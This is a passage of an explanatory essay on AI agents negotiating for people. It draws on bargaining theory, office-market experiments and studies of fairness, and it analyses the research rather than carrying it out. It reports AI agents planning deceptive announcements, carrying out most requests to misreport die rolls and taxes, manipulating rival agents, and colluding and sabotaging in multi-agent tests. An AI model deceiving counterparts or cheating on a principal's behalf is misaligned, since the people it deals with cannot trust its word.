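With the small bonus, a person risks $1 to gain $19, while with the large one they risk $81 to gain $108. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to avoid an extremely tough agent, but a poor reason to avoid a slightly tough one.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a far more general version. They ask which aims selection favours when it depends on actual earnings. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias in what a player wants, some degree of that bias raises the player's actual earnings if opponents can see it. A slight bias moves the player only slightly from the best choice, which barely reduces earnings, but its effect on opponents is usually larger. This result challenges Friedman's argument about profit-maximising firms.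 The paper also gives an example in which biased aims survive even though opponents see them only imperfectly.

The bias in their theorem could be spite or altruism, depending on how opponents respond, just as owners want aggressive managers in one kind of market and gentle ones in another. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) identifies a class of bargaining procedures in which visible toughness is an advantage and the population settles at a moderate level of it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds that tough behaviour survives in one game where both sides make demands, and may waste almost all the gains. It also finds that when one side makes a single offer, selection eliminates toughness unless the person making the offer can see that the other is committed to refusing a low one.

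Visibility can also help principals escape the dilemma. In "Evolution of Preferences" (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, stable outcomes are equilibria of the original game, much as in Katz. When everybody can, a stable outcome must be efficient. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai likewise show in "Observable Contracts" (1991) that if everyone knows the contracts, delegation can support any outcome that leaves no way to make one principal better off without hurting another. In the two-firm example, one such outcome has each firm making 22.5 units and earning $1,012.50. The owners would be better off, but buyers would pay $55 instead of the original $40.

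### What others can know about an AI agent

An AI agent's conduct depends on its underlying model, the provider's settings and what the user has told it. The other side may well know the model or be able to guess it, but the rest is usually private. Hadfield and Koh note that system prompts, the standing instructions added to a user's own, are generally hidden. Tom's agent may be able to identify Muse but not to see what Nadia typed.

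Nadia's agent could announce that it has no authority to go below $160, but any agent can say this even if it is false. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such announcements are by having three leading AI models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent formed a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Agents that broke their word had mostly planned to do so, in over 90% of cases where deception was most common. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated other agents' announcements as binding while others ignored them, which led to differences in earnings that began in the first round and lasted to the end. Stating a limit might therefore get Nadia $20 more from one buyer's agent and nothing more from another's.

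A model's reputation could be more convincing than anything it announces. If people learned that one provider's agents never move from their first limit, users of those agents would have Schelling's advantage without showing anyone their instructions. Like the insurance company, the provider would have a reputation across millions of deals that it would damage by giving way in one. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers discover each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. Nadia and Tom will probably never trade again, but their agents' models may negotiate with each other thousands of times a day, and a provider could learn from the records how a model usually behaves. That usual behavior is a weaker guide to any one sale if users can easily make the agent softer or tougher.

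Agents may eventually be able to prove their commitments. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's source code before deciding what to do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a possible way to verify commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that people will have incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, and calls this ability "dual-use" because it can both support cooperation and create new risks.

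*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) illustrates the risk with two people, Rita and Robert, who prefer different restaurants. If Rita uses her AI assistant to commit to her choice first, Robert can go along with it or eat elsewhere, and he may feel coerced. He could also bypass the assistant and talk to Rita.

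## Whether tough agents do better: the experiments

A tough agent earns more if the other side gives in and nothing if the other side walks away. Theory shows when each outcome is likely, but not how today's AI agents react to a hard bargainer. Several research groups have tested this by having agents bargain with one another, mostly in invented negotiations but in two cases over people's real belongings. Their results are relevant to the worry's second premise, mainly to the claim that agents that push harder do better against rivals.

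### Tough instructions in two office markets

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without checking in with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

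The real market was one of four run in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Anthropic told the employees which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after they had completed a survey. Because the people and goods were the same, individual sales can be compared across markets. One person's agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 when it ran on Opus, and sold it to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku.

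Employees also asked for different bargaining styles. One wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, while another told his agent to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

| Estimated effect on | Stronger model | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher (not significant) | 5.2 points higher (not significant) |
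| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | about $1 higher, allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | $0.56 higher (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that a difference this large could quite easily arise by chance. The median sale price was $12, so the stronger model's gains of around $2.50 were substantial. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

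Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more on average. Almost all of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for asking price. Perhaps these sellers owned better things. But if they were asking more for similar things, the high asking price was part of their toughness, and adjusting for it hides some of the effect. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

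The estimates are also imprecise. The result for aggressive buyers is consistent with anything from saving about $3 to paying about $4 more, so their instructions might have saved them as much as a stronger model would have. Project Deal gives no good evidence that tough instructions help, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

Anthropic controlled the instructions more closely in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 people took part. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone went home with a book. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

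On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, whereas agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so looking after other people did leave their principals slightly worse off on average. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether narrower goals help, because the ruthless agents had one aim and the cooperative agents had two.

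There may have been little room for hard bargaining, since an agent can refuse a book but cannot demand $20 more for one. The 0.02 figure also compares ruthless and cooperative agents trading in the same market, so it doesn't show how either kind would do in a market of its own. In the earlier example, hard and soft agents earned the same once two thirds of agents were hard, but everyone was worse off than when all agents were soft.

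Both scores depend on Claude's ranking of the books, which often differed from the participant's own. Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books and checked, for each pair, whether the agent put the same one first. The agents did so for 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Still, if the books on the trading floor were similar to these ten, an agent that swapped one book for another it ranked higher would have left its participant with a book they liked less about four times in ten.

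Part of the 0.12 gain from a stronger model would therefore probably disappear if people scored the books themselves. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. In its report, Anthropic suggests testing whether an agent has understood its client, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*.

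### Skill, firmness and toughness

Some of the stronger model's advantage in Project Deal may have come from firmer bargaining. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent working from the same interview listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. If these sales are typical, people who choose a stronger model for its general ability will also get a firmer bargainer, whether or not they want one.

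Whether that counts as toughness depends on how firmly the owner would have bargained. For an owner who would have asked for $60 in person, the Opus agent was as firm as the owner and the Haiku agent was too soft. An agent that stops giving things away has become better rather than tougher.

Agents built on weaker models can be much too soft. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. With the least capable models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2% of negotiations. The share was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the most capable ones. An agent that learns to refuse such contracts earns more and also serves its principal, so evidence that firmer agents often earn more is not enough to support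 the worry.

The employees in Project Deal could not easily tell how well their agents had done, and people who do not notice a worse deal have little reason to change agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

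### Counting the deals that fail

Instructions mattered more in a competition organised by researchers at MIT. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other. Their first account covers about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants. All the agents in it ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Liang and Xu report that the count has since risen to 182,812 negotiations, with 286 people writing instructions.

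The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job offer. With the chair, every dollar one side gained came from the other. The lease and the job offer each had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading one term for another. For example, a tenant who cares most about the rent might accept a longer lease in return for lower rent.

The researchers used another AI model to score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning a friendly manner and an understanding of what the other side needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often, both over the chair and in the negotiations with several terms. In the latter, their other results depended on whether the failures counted:

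| Warm agents compared with cold ones | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Value claimed for their own side | More | Less |
| Value created for both sides together | More | No clear difference |

Warm agents got less out of each deal, but they closed enough extra deals to come out ahead. Dominant agents, whose instructions stressed assertiveness, claimed more value when they reached a deal. Judged on completed deals alone, a cold, dominant agent is therefore the better choice, but counting failed deals gives people good reason to want a warm one. Warm agents earned more only when failed deals are counted, although Realtid, repeating a summary from MIT's business school, reports that they did better throughout than cold and ruthless ones.

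Whether a tough agent is worth using depends on how often it closes a deal and how much it gains when it does. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains $45 per deal, for an average of $40.50 per negotiation. A tough agent that gains $55 per deal has to close at least 74% of its negotiations to match that. It is the better choice if it closes 80%, for an average of $44, but not if it closes 65%, for an average of less than $36.

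However, an agent can be both warm and tough, for example by being charming while refusing to go below $160. Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth and dominance separately. Nobody assigned the styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. With this many negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

Some agents also did well by manipulating their rivals, for instance by getting them to reveal private information. The overall winner combined the preparation that negotiation courses teach with techniques specific to AI.

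Several things could explain why instructions made a clear difference here but not in Anthropic's markets. The contestants wanted to win and refined their instructions over practice rounds, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. The organisers had also picked a model that followed instructions closely. Most users of Muse or dots will probably behave more like the employees, but a company whose business depends on negotiation has a strong incentive to behave like the contestants.

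### What a refusal costs

A negotiator whose offer is refused often loses only the time it takes to make another. Qian, Zhu and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, studied a game of this kind in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody. Each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, the first could give the second blue chips in return for green ones, and both could gain. The players took turns to propose trades, nine in all, and received their gains in cash.

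The researchers then replayed the same games with AI agents, using language models in some groups and Bayesian agents in others. The Bayesian agents are programs built for this game. They estimate how much each chip is worth to the other players, revise those estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and always propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. Even so, their groups captured between 74% and 80% of the largest possible gain. In the version with three colours, groups of people captured 59% and groups using the model GPT-4o captured 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Language models tended to make generous offers, giving up to five chips for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have lost them money. Their partners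 usually accepted their offers.

The Bayesian agents probably did well because they were good at finding worthwhile trades, not because they bargained aggressively. The percentages measure what all three players gained together, and a harder bargain only moves money from one player to another. The groups were also never mixed, so no Bayesian agent could exploit a generous language model.

They were also aggressive only when making proposals. They accepted any trade proposed to them that left them even slightly better off, whereas the tough delegates that theorists recommend turn down small gains to get larger ones. In the chip game, a refused proposal used up one turn and gave the other players useful information. If two agents had both insisted on a large share, they could have used up all nine turns without trading. Qian and colleagues warn that frequent refusals could be a disadvantage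 where people deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect.

Newer language models may be less generous than the two in this study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both date from 2024. The newer models in Liang and Xu's experiment bargained for longer. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds, or about two refused offers for every deal. In the theoretical benchmark, fully rational bargainers would have needed an average of only 1.25 rounds.

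The deal in this experiment lost value with every round, so refusals made it worth less. Delay used up between 21% and 34% of the available value, depending on how fast the value shrank. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but they found better contracts. Before subtracting the loss from delay, they captured 98.9% of the possible value, while the weakest models captured 91.0%.

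To test the agents, Liang and Xu assumed a rate at which value shrinks, and whether holding out is worthwhile depends heavily on that rate. Nadia and Tom have $80 to share over the bicycle. Nadia could accept an offer of half, or her agent could refuse two offers and end up with 60% of what is left. If each refusal shrinks the amount by 10%, because Tom is losing interest, $64.80 is left and she gets $38.88, which is less than the $40 she could have accepted. If each refusal shrinks it by only 5%, she gets $43.32 and does better by holding out. When two agents exchange offers within seconds, a refusal may not shrink the amount at all.

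The rate of agreement also affects selection. Liang and Xu's agents were not instructed to be tough, so two agents that both mean to hold out may agree far less often than 98.9% of the time. But if deliberately tough agents agreed anywhere near that often, little would stop them from spreading. In the earlier example, once hard agents agreed with each other in 60% of negotiations, they replaced all the soft ones.

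### The agent on the other side

The clearest sign that toughness can help comes from an experiment in which Liang and Xu told each agent how much delay would cost. They could choose any figure, whatever delay really cost the agent's principal, so a buyer in a hurry could send an agent that behaved as if it had plenty of time. Both agents knew both figures. Among the factors the experiment varied, patience, as set by these figures, accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gains. The model's capability, who made the first offer and the kind of demand the buyer faced together accounted for the other 10%.

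In this experiment, an instruction mattered far more than the model's strength, the opposite of what Anthropic found in its two markets. The theory of tough delegates may explain this. In Project Deal, nobody could see that an agent had instructions to start low, and nothing stopped that agent from giving way later. In the supply-chain negotiations, the rules disclosed each agent's patience to the other. Tom's agent has no such guarantee of how patient Nadia's agent is. Even when patience was visible, the patience setting that earned a principal the most depended on the model and on whether the principal was buying or selling.

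Results also depend heavily on the other side's model. When models from the same provider bargained with each other, buyers took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen agents were evidently strong buyers or weak sellers, and matches between providers suggest the latter, because Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Google's kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer.

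In Project Deal, Anthropic compared two models from the same family, and the stronger one reliably got better terms. Greater capability also helped within OpenAI's family in Liang and Xu's experiment, where replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But across providers, a model's bargaining habits could outweigh its capability, so Project Deal's result may not hold when agents come from different providers.

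So an agent's results depend partly on which agents it has dealt with. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though the goods differed between the two cases. Early results may overstate what late adopters will gain, as in the example of hard and soft agents.

### Repeated dealings

Almost all of these negotiations were one-off. The players in the chip game were anonymous strangers with no reputation to lose, yet people offered roughly even trades. Qian and colleagues suggest that these people may have expected other humans to turn down anything less fair.

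The impression an agent leaves matters when the parties will deal with each other again. In the MIT competition, agents rated each negotiation afterwards and gave warm opponents better ratings. Human negotiators' ratings were moderately correlated with the agents' ratings, so people may react in a similar way. A good impression doesn't help in a one-off sale of a chair between strangers, but it could help a tenant a lot when the lease runs out and they have to negotiate with the same landlord again. But an agent known for never backing down might receive better first offers, like the insurance company in Schelling's example. None of these experiments ran long enough to show which effect is larger.

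### What friendly markets leave out

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were volunteers who worked together, had $100 from their employer to spend and would meet face to face to exchange the goods. With more than 500 items on offer, a failed deal hardly mattered. This may be another reason aggressive instructions achieved so little, because a seller who received a very low offer could wait for another buyer. A tenant who has to move by the end of the month cannot wait, so a landlord's agent that knew the date could press much harder.

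Every agent in the two office markets also came from the same provider, and neither market included a business whose agent had learned from a million earlier sales. The MIT competition came closer to a contest between determined opponents, but its participants competed for prizes and recognition and risked none of their own money.

Employees in Project Deal also could not find out that their agent had lost out to an aggressive one and send a tougher agent the following week. Responses like this would turn one person's advantage into a general shift towards toughness. Qian and colleagues think that people who realise they are facing a conciliatory AI model may start to bargain more aggressively, and that repeated contact with agents that take all they can might weaken people's own habits of fairness.

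The agents may not behave as amicably in other settings either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, the same family of models that traded ping-pong balls in the office.

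## What happens to people's own wishes about fairness and relationships

People who bargain in person often hold back, perhaps because they want to be fair, want to be liked, or expect to deal with the other person again. The worry's fourth premise is that the results people use to judge agents omit part of what they care about. Wishes like these are easy to leave out because a price doesn't show them.

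Suppose Lena rents a flat for $1,500 a month and her lease is about to end. Similar flats nearby cost $1,400, so she tells her agent to get the rent down. She also gets on well with her landlord, who once fixed her boiler on a Sunday, and she hopes to stay for years. She may not tell the agent any of this because it seems too obvious. If she adds "but be nice about it", the agent may take that as advice about tone and send a very polite demand. And if the landlord's agent refuses to lower the rent, her agent may threaten that she will move out, which Lena would never have done in person.

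### Human delegates and fair shares

Economists first studied this problem with human agents. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with another person or hired an agent to decide for them. The recipients, who had no say, received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

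*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) reviews an experiment in which principals could choose agents by their past decisions and agents earned a fixed fee for each job. In the first five rounds, recipients did about as well as they did without agents. Principals then moved towards the agents who gave least away, and sharing declined. This small-scale selection did not require any principal to ask for selfishness, and a stingy agent's only gain from a decision was a better chance of the next job.

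Hamman and colleagues suggest that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied what happens when others can punish an unfair outcome. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. More people delegated under threat of punishment, because the punishment could then fall on the agent. But agents tended to choose fairer outcomes because they could be punished, and the rate of fair outcomes was very similar to the rate without delegation.

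An AI agent has no such reason to be careful, since a landlord can't punish software. Lena has a reason to restrain her agent if the landlord blames her for its threats, but less of one if he blames the app, because she can then get the lower rent and keep his goodwill.

The principals in these experiments may not have wanted to be fair. Some may only have wanted to avoid looking unfair, and a selfish agent would suit them. The experiments compare what people did with and without an agent, but they can't show which behavior each person would endorse on reflection. The fourth premise depends on there being people like Lena, who would be unhappy to learn what her agent had said.

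### When the other side can refuse

Lena's landlord can turn her down, unlike the recipients in those experiments. Economists study this situation with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. When people play it themselves, about half of proposers offer an even split, and responders often refuse offers below 20% of the total.

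Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use a delegate or chose to. Responders who used one got a smaller share if the proposer could not observe the arrangement, because proposers expected a delegate to accept a tough offer. In Koçkesen and Ok's theoretical example, by contrast, hiring an agent led the other side to expect firmness and offer more.

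The result for responders suggests that people can gain money by being ready to take offence at low offers. If landlords assume that an AI agent will accept anything slightly better than nothing, as the Bayesian agents in the chip game did, Lena could get worse offers through her agent than she would in person.

Other experiments point the other way. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals hired agents who competed for the work, and the agents' offers were significantly higher than the offers principals made themselves. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent* found no evidence that proposers became more selfish when an intermediary stood between them and the responder.

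| Experiment | Could the other side refuse? | What the agents stood to gain | Result with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamman and colleagues | No | A fixed fee when hired | Recipients got much less |
| Fershtman and Gneezy | Yes | More pay for higher returns | Proposers kept more |
| Choy and colleagues | Yes | Work in a competitive market | Offers were higher |
| *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent* | Yes | No stake in the result | No sign of more selfish proposals |

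Competition among agents was associated with less sharing when recipients were powerless and higher offers when they could refuse. Choy and colleagues conclude that the power to refuse and the terms of the agents' contracts both matter. A landlord with other tenants waiting therefore has some protection from Lena's agent, but Lena has much less protection from his agent if she has nowhere else to go.

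### How an agent reads an instruction

People often express a wish about fairness as a limit. Lena might say, "Don't push him below $1,420," because she would feel guilty about paying less. The agent may treat $1,420 as her target, when she only meant that it should not go lower.

Human agents made this kind of inference in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent*. Proposers gave an agent a preferred offer, a maximum or a minimum, and the agent then made an offer to the responder. Unless a limit ruled out the offer an agent wanted to make, the agent treated it just like a stated preference. When a proposer allowed up to $7 out of $10, for example, the agent's offer moved towards $7. If Lena's agent reads limits in the same way, it will push the landlord towards the limit she set to protect him.

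Limits that people set in advance can also cause deals to fail. The same paper describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which 6% of negotiations failed when people bargained face to face, compared with roughly 15% when one of them could instruct an agent only once beforehand. The main cause was the limit the principal had set. Whether the agent earned a flat fee or a commission made little difference.

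### Vague goals and dishonest results

Vague instructions can let people get a result they would be ashamed to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking participants to report the results of ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

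| How the participant handled the reports | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked example data for training the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one, whereas a person using the dial only has to turn it towards profit, and the program determines how to misreport the roll. The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

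The 15% figure depends on how Köbis and colleagues counted cheating. The dial had seven settings, and they counted everything short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who moved it by one notch counted as dishonest, although they may have given it less thought than someone who wrote a false rule. But changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the result, and there is a large gap in cheating even between people who wrote rules and people who used example data.

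An instruction such as "Get the rent down" resembles the dial because it names a result and leaves the method open. Most people will type instructions to a personal agent in ordinary language, which Köbis and colleagues also tested. By the participants' own account, about 25% of written instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with rules. In the die task, people asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. In a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare an average of 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Ordinary language therefore seems much less risky than a profit dial, and a provider that replaced a text box with a "toughness" slider could increase cheating.

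The agents' behavior differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. All four models are at least about two years old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective with three of the four models.

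A human representative has their own conscience. If Lena asked a friend to tell the landlord that she had found a cheaper flat when she hadn't, the friend might refuse, and Lena might then think better of it. If an agent simply sends the message, she loses that second opinion. The die-roll experiment, however, shows how people and machines handle lying, which is a clear wrong. Bargaining too hard with a landlord is different because reasonable people disagree about what a fair rent is.

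Köbis and colleagues also let people choose agents based on their past die reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. As in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, principals could get a selfish result through their choice of agent, without giving a selfish instruction.

### Deciding in advance can make people more cooperative

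Han and colleagues list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. They are right to leave it open, because some experiments have found that people behave better when they act through a machine.

Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people who programmed a machine to act for them in a social dilemma cooperated more than people who acted directly. In another experiment by de Melo, people acting through machines also behaved more fairly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who describe both studies, add that people behaved just as fairly when they had no machine and wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation. The benefit seems to come from planning ahead, which makes people think about long-term consequences and keeps them from reacting impulsively.

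This could help Lena. If the landlord sends a rude reply, she might reply rudely too and regret it, whereas an agent with a settled plan to stay on good terms can ignore the insult. But she has to make that plan first. Participants who set out a choice for every situation had to consider what they would do if the other side was unkind, which a person who types five words into an app has not done.

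Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in a game about a shared risk. Six players each start with 40 units of money, and in each of ten rounds they pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. A fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20 if the group succeeds. Someone who pays nothing keeps 40 if the others pay enough to reach the target, but only 4 on average if the group fails.

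| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents that people chose from five types | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that people set up themselves | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

People tended to avoid the type of agent that never paid, even though the five types were named only by letters and the instructions didn't describe any of them as fair. When people set up their own agents, only about 8% created one that paid nothing. Many designed agents that paid more when others paid too little.

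The samples are small enough that two more successes among the 12 human groups would have nearly closed the gap. Earnings also varied more when agents played, so a group could succeed while some members did more than their share.

The game also differs from a negotiation over rent. Everyone loses if the group fails, so paying a fair share is prudent as well as kind, and an agent helps by sticking to the plan. In the sharing experiments by Hamman and colleagues, every dollar for the recipient was a dollar less for the principal. Lena's situation resembles both, since she and the landlord would both lose if she moved out, but their interests in the rent itself are opposed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. Those studies are closer to what personal agents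 do, and they support the fourth premise more than the shared-risk game weakens it.

An agent that behaves well may also get little credit for it. In mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of the human players thought that people had contributed more than agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. So Lena might not get her wish for the landlord to like her, even if her agent treats him fairly. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a more encouraging result. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. AI agents overcame it when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

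### Even trades and larger gains

A person who keeps control of a negotiation can protect these wishes directly, but may give something up by doing so. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with 243 people in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help available. An *adviser* suggested a move, which the person could change. A *coach* commented on a move the person had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the person could not veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people could play any turn without help.

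When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Participants in the other experiments also liked to keep control. In both Köbis experiments with written instructions, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, as did most of those who delegated in the shared-risk game.

In earlier games, groups without AI captured about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to a delegate raised that by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. However, the delegate's advantage is no longer statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

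Zhu and colleagues think people limited the effect of the adviser and the coach. People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 31% of people changed an offer after hearing from the coach. On their own, people favoured even trades, as in the earlier games.

Insisting on trading equal numbers of chips can rule out a deal that benefits both people. Suppose Ana values blue chips at 60 cents each and Ben values them at 90 cents, while both value green chips at 50 cents. If Ana gives Ben one blue chip for one green, she loses 10 cents, so she will refuse. If she gives him three blue chips for four green ones, she gains 20 cents and he gains 70. If they insist on equal numbers, they miss this combined gain of 90 cents. Equal numbers are also a poor guide to fairness, because the two people need not gain equally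 from such a trade.

Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe even trades as signals that build trust and long-term relationships. That may be true among colleagues or neighbours, but their experiment can't show it. The players were strangers with pseudonyms like Bear and Bird who met for a single session, and nobody measured whether an even trade made others more trusting. People may also have been cautious or rushed. The AI took more than ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to respond, and more than a third of the changes to the adviser's offers made the trade larger.

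The study is more useful as a warning about how to judge agents. It measured success by the value of the chips, so anything people gave up for the sake of a relationship counted as a loss. That measure can't distinguish a person who edits an agent's offer to be kind from one who edits it by mistake.

### Whether an agent should raise fairness itself

If Lena says nothing about her landlord, her agent can assume that she cares only about the rent, assume that she wants to be as considerate as most people, or ask her. Asking seems best when the person will deal with the other side again, because a question takes little time and the answer could change the agent's whole approach. In Project Swap, agents told to look after everyone did only slightly worse for the people they represented, so Lena might give up little by asking her agent to be considerate.

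An agent's question can push people towards an answer. Few would say no to "Do you want to treat your landlord fairly?" Someone who would have been happy to bargain hard might feel obliged to go easy, and might reasonably resent being lectured by an app. The agent can avoid this by asking about facts and trade-offs, such as whether a tenant hopes to renew next year and what she would give up to avoid a quarrel.

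It can also tell her how much money is at stake. Suppose a threat to leave would bring the rent down to $1,400, while an offer to sign a two-year lease would bring it down to $1,440 and please the landlord. The threat would save her $40 more a month, or $480 a year. But if it also added 10 percentage points to the chance that he ends her tenancy after a year, and moving would cost her $3,000, that added risk would cost her $300 on average. The threat would then leave her only $180 ahead over the year, or $15 a month.

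Much of Lena's wish for a good relationship is therefore a financial interest that this month's rent doesn't show. An agent that knew she wanted to stay could take account of it without knowing anything about her feelings. But only Lena can say whether she would pay $15 a month to stay on good terms with the man downstairs.

Now suppose she generously tells her agent, "If he says he can't afford it, leave it." The landlord's agent says that, but her agent discovers that the landlord has just cut the rent on an identical flat upstairs to $1,400. She gave the instruction believing he would say this only if it were true, so pressing on could in principle be the faithful choice. It would be better for her agent to tell her what it found and let her decide. If it can't reach her in time, it should probably do as she said, because she can ask for a lower rent later but can't easily take back an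 accusation of lying.

But if Lena knows about the flat upstairs and still wants to let the matter drop, perhaps because she is grateful about the boiler or dislikes arguing over money, her agent has no mistake to correct. Overriding her would replace her aim with its own. The money she would save would not justify this, because she knew about it and chose to give it up.

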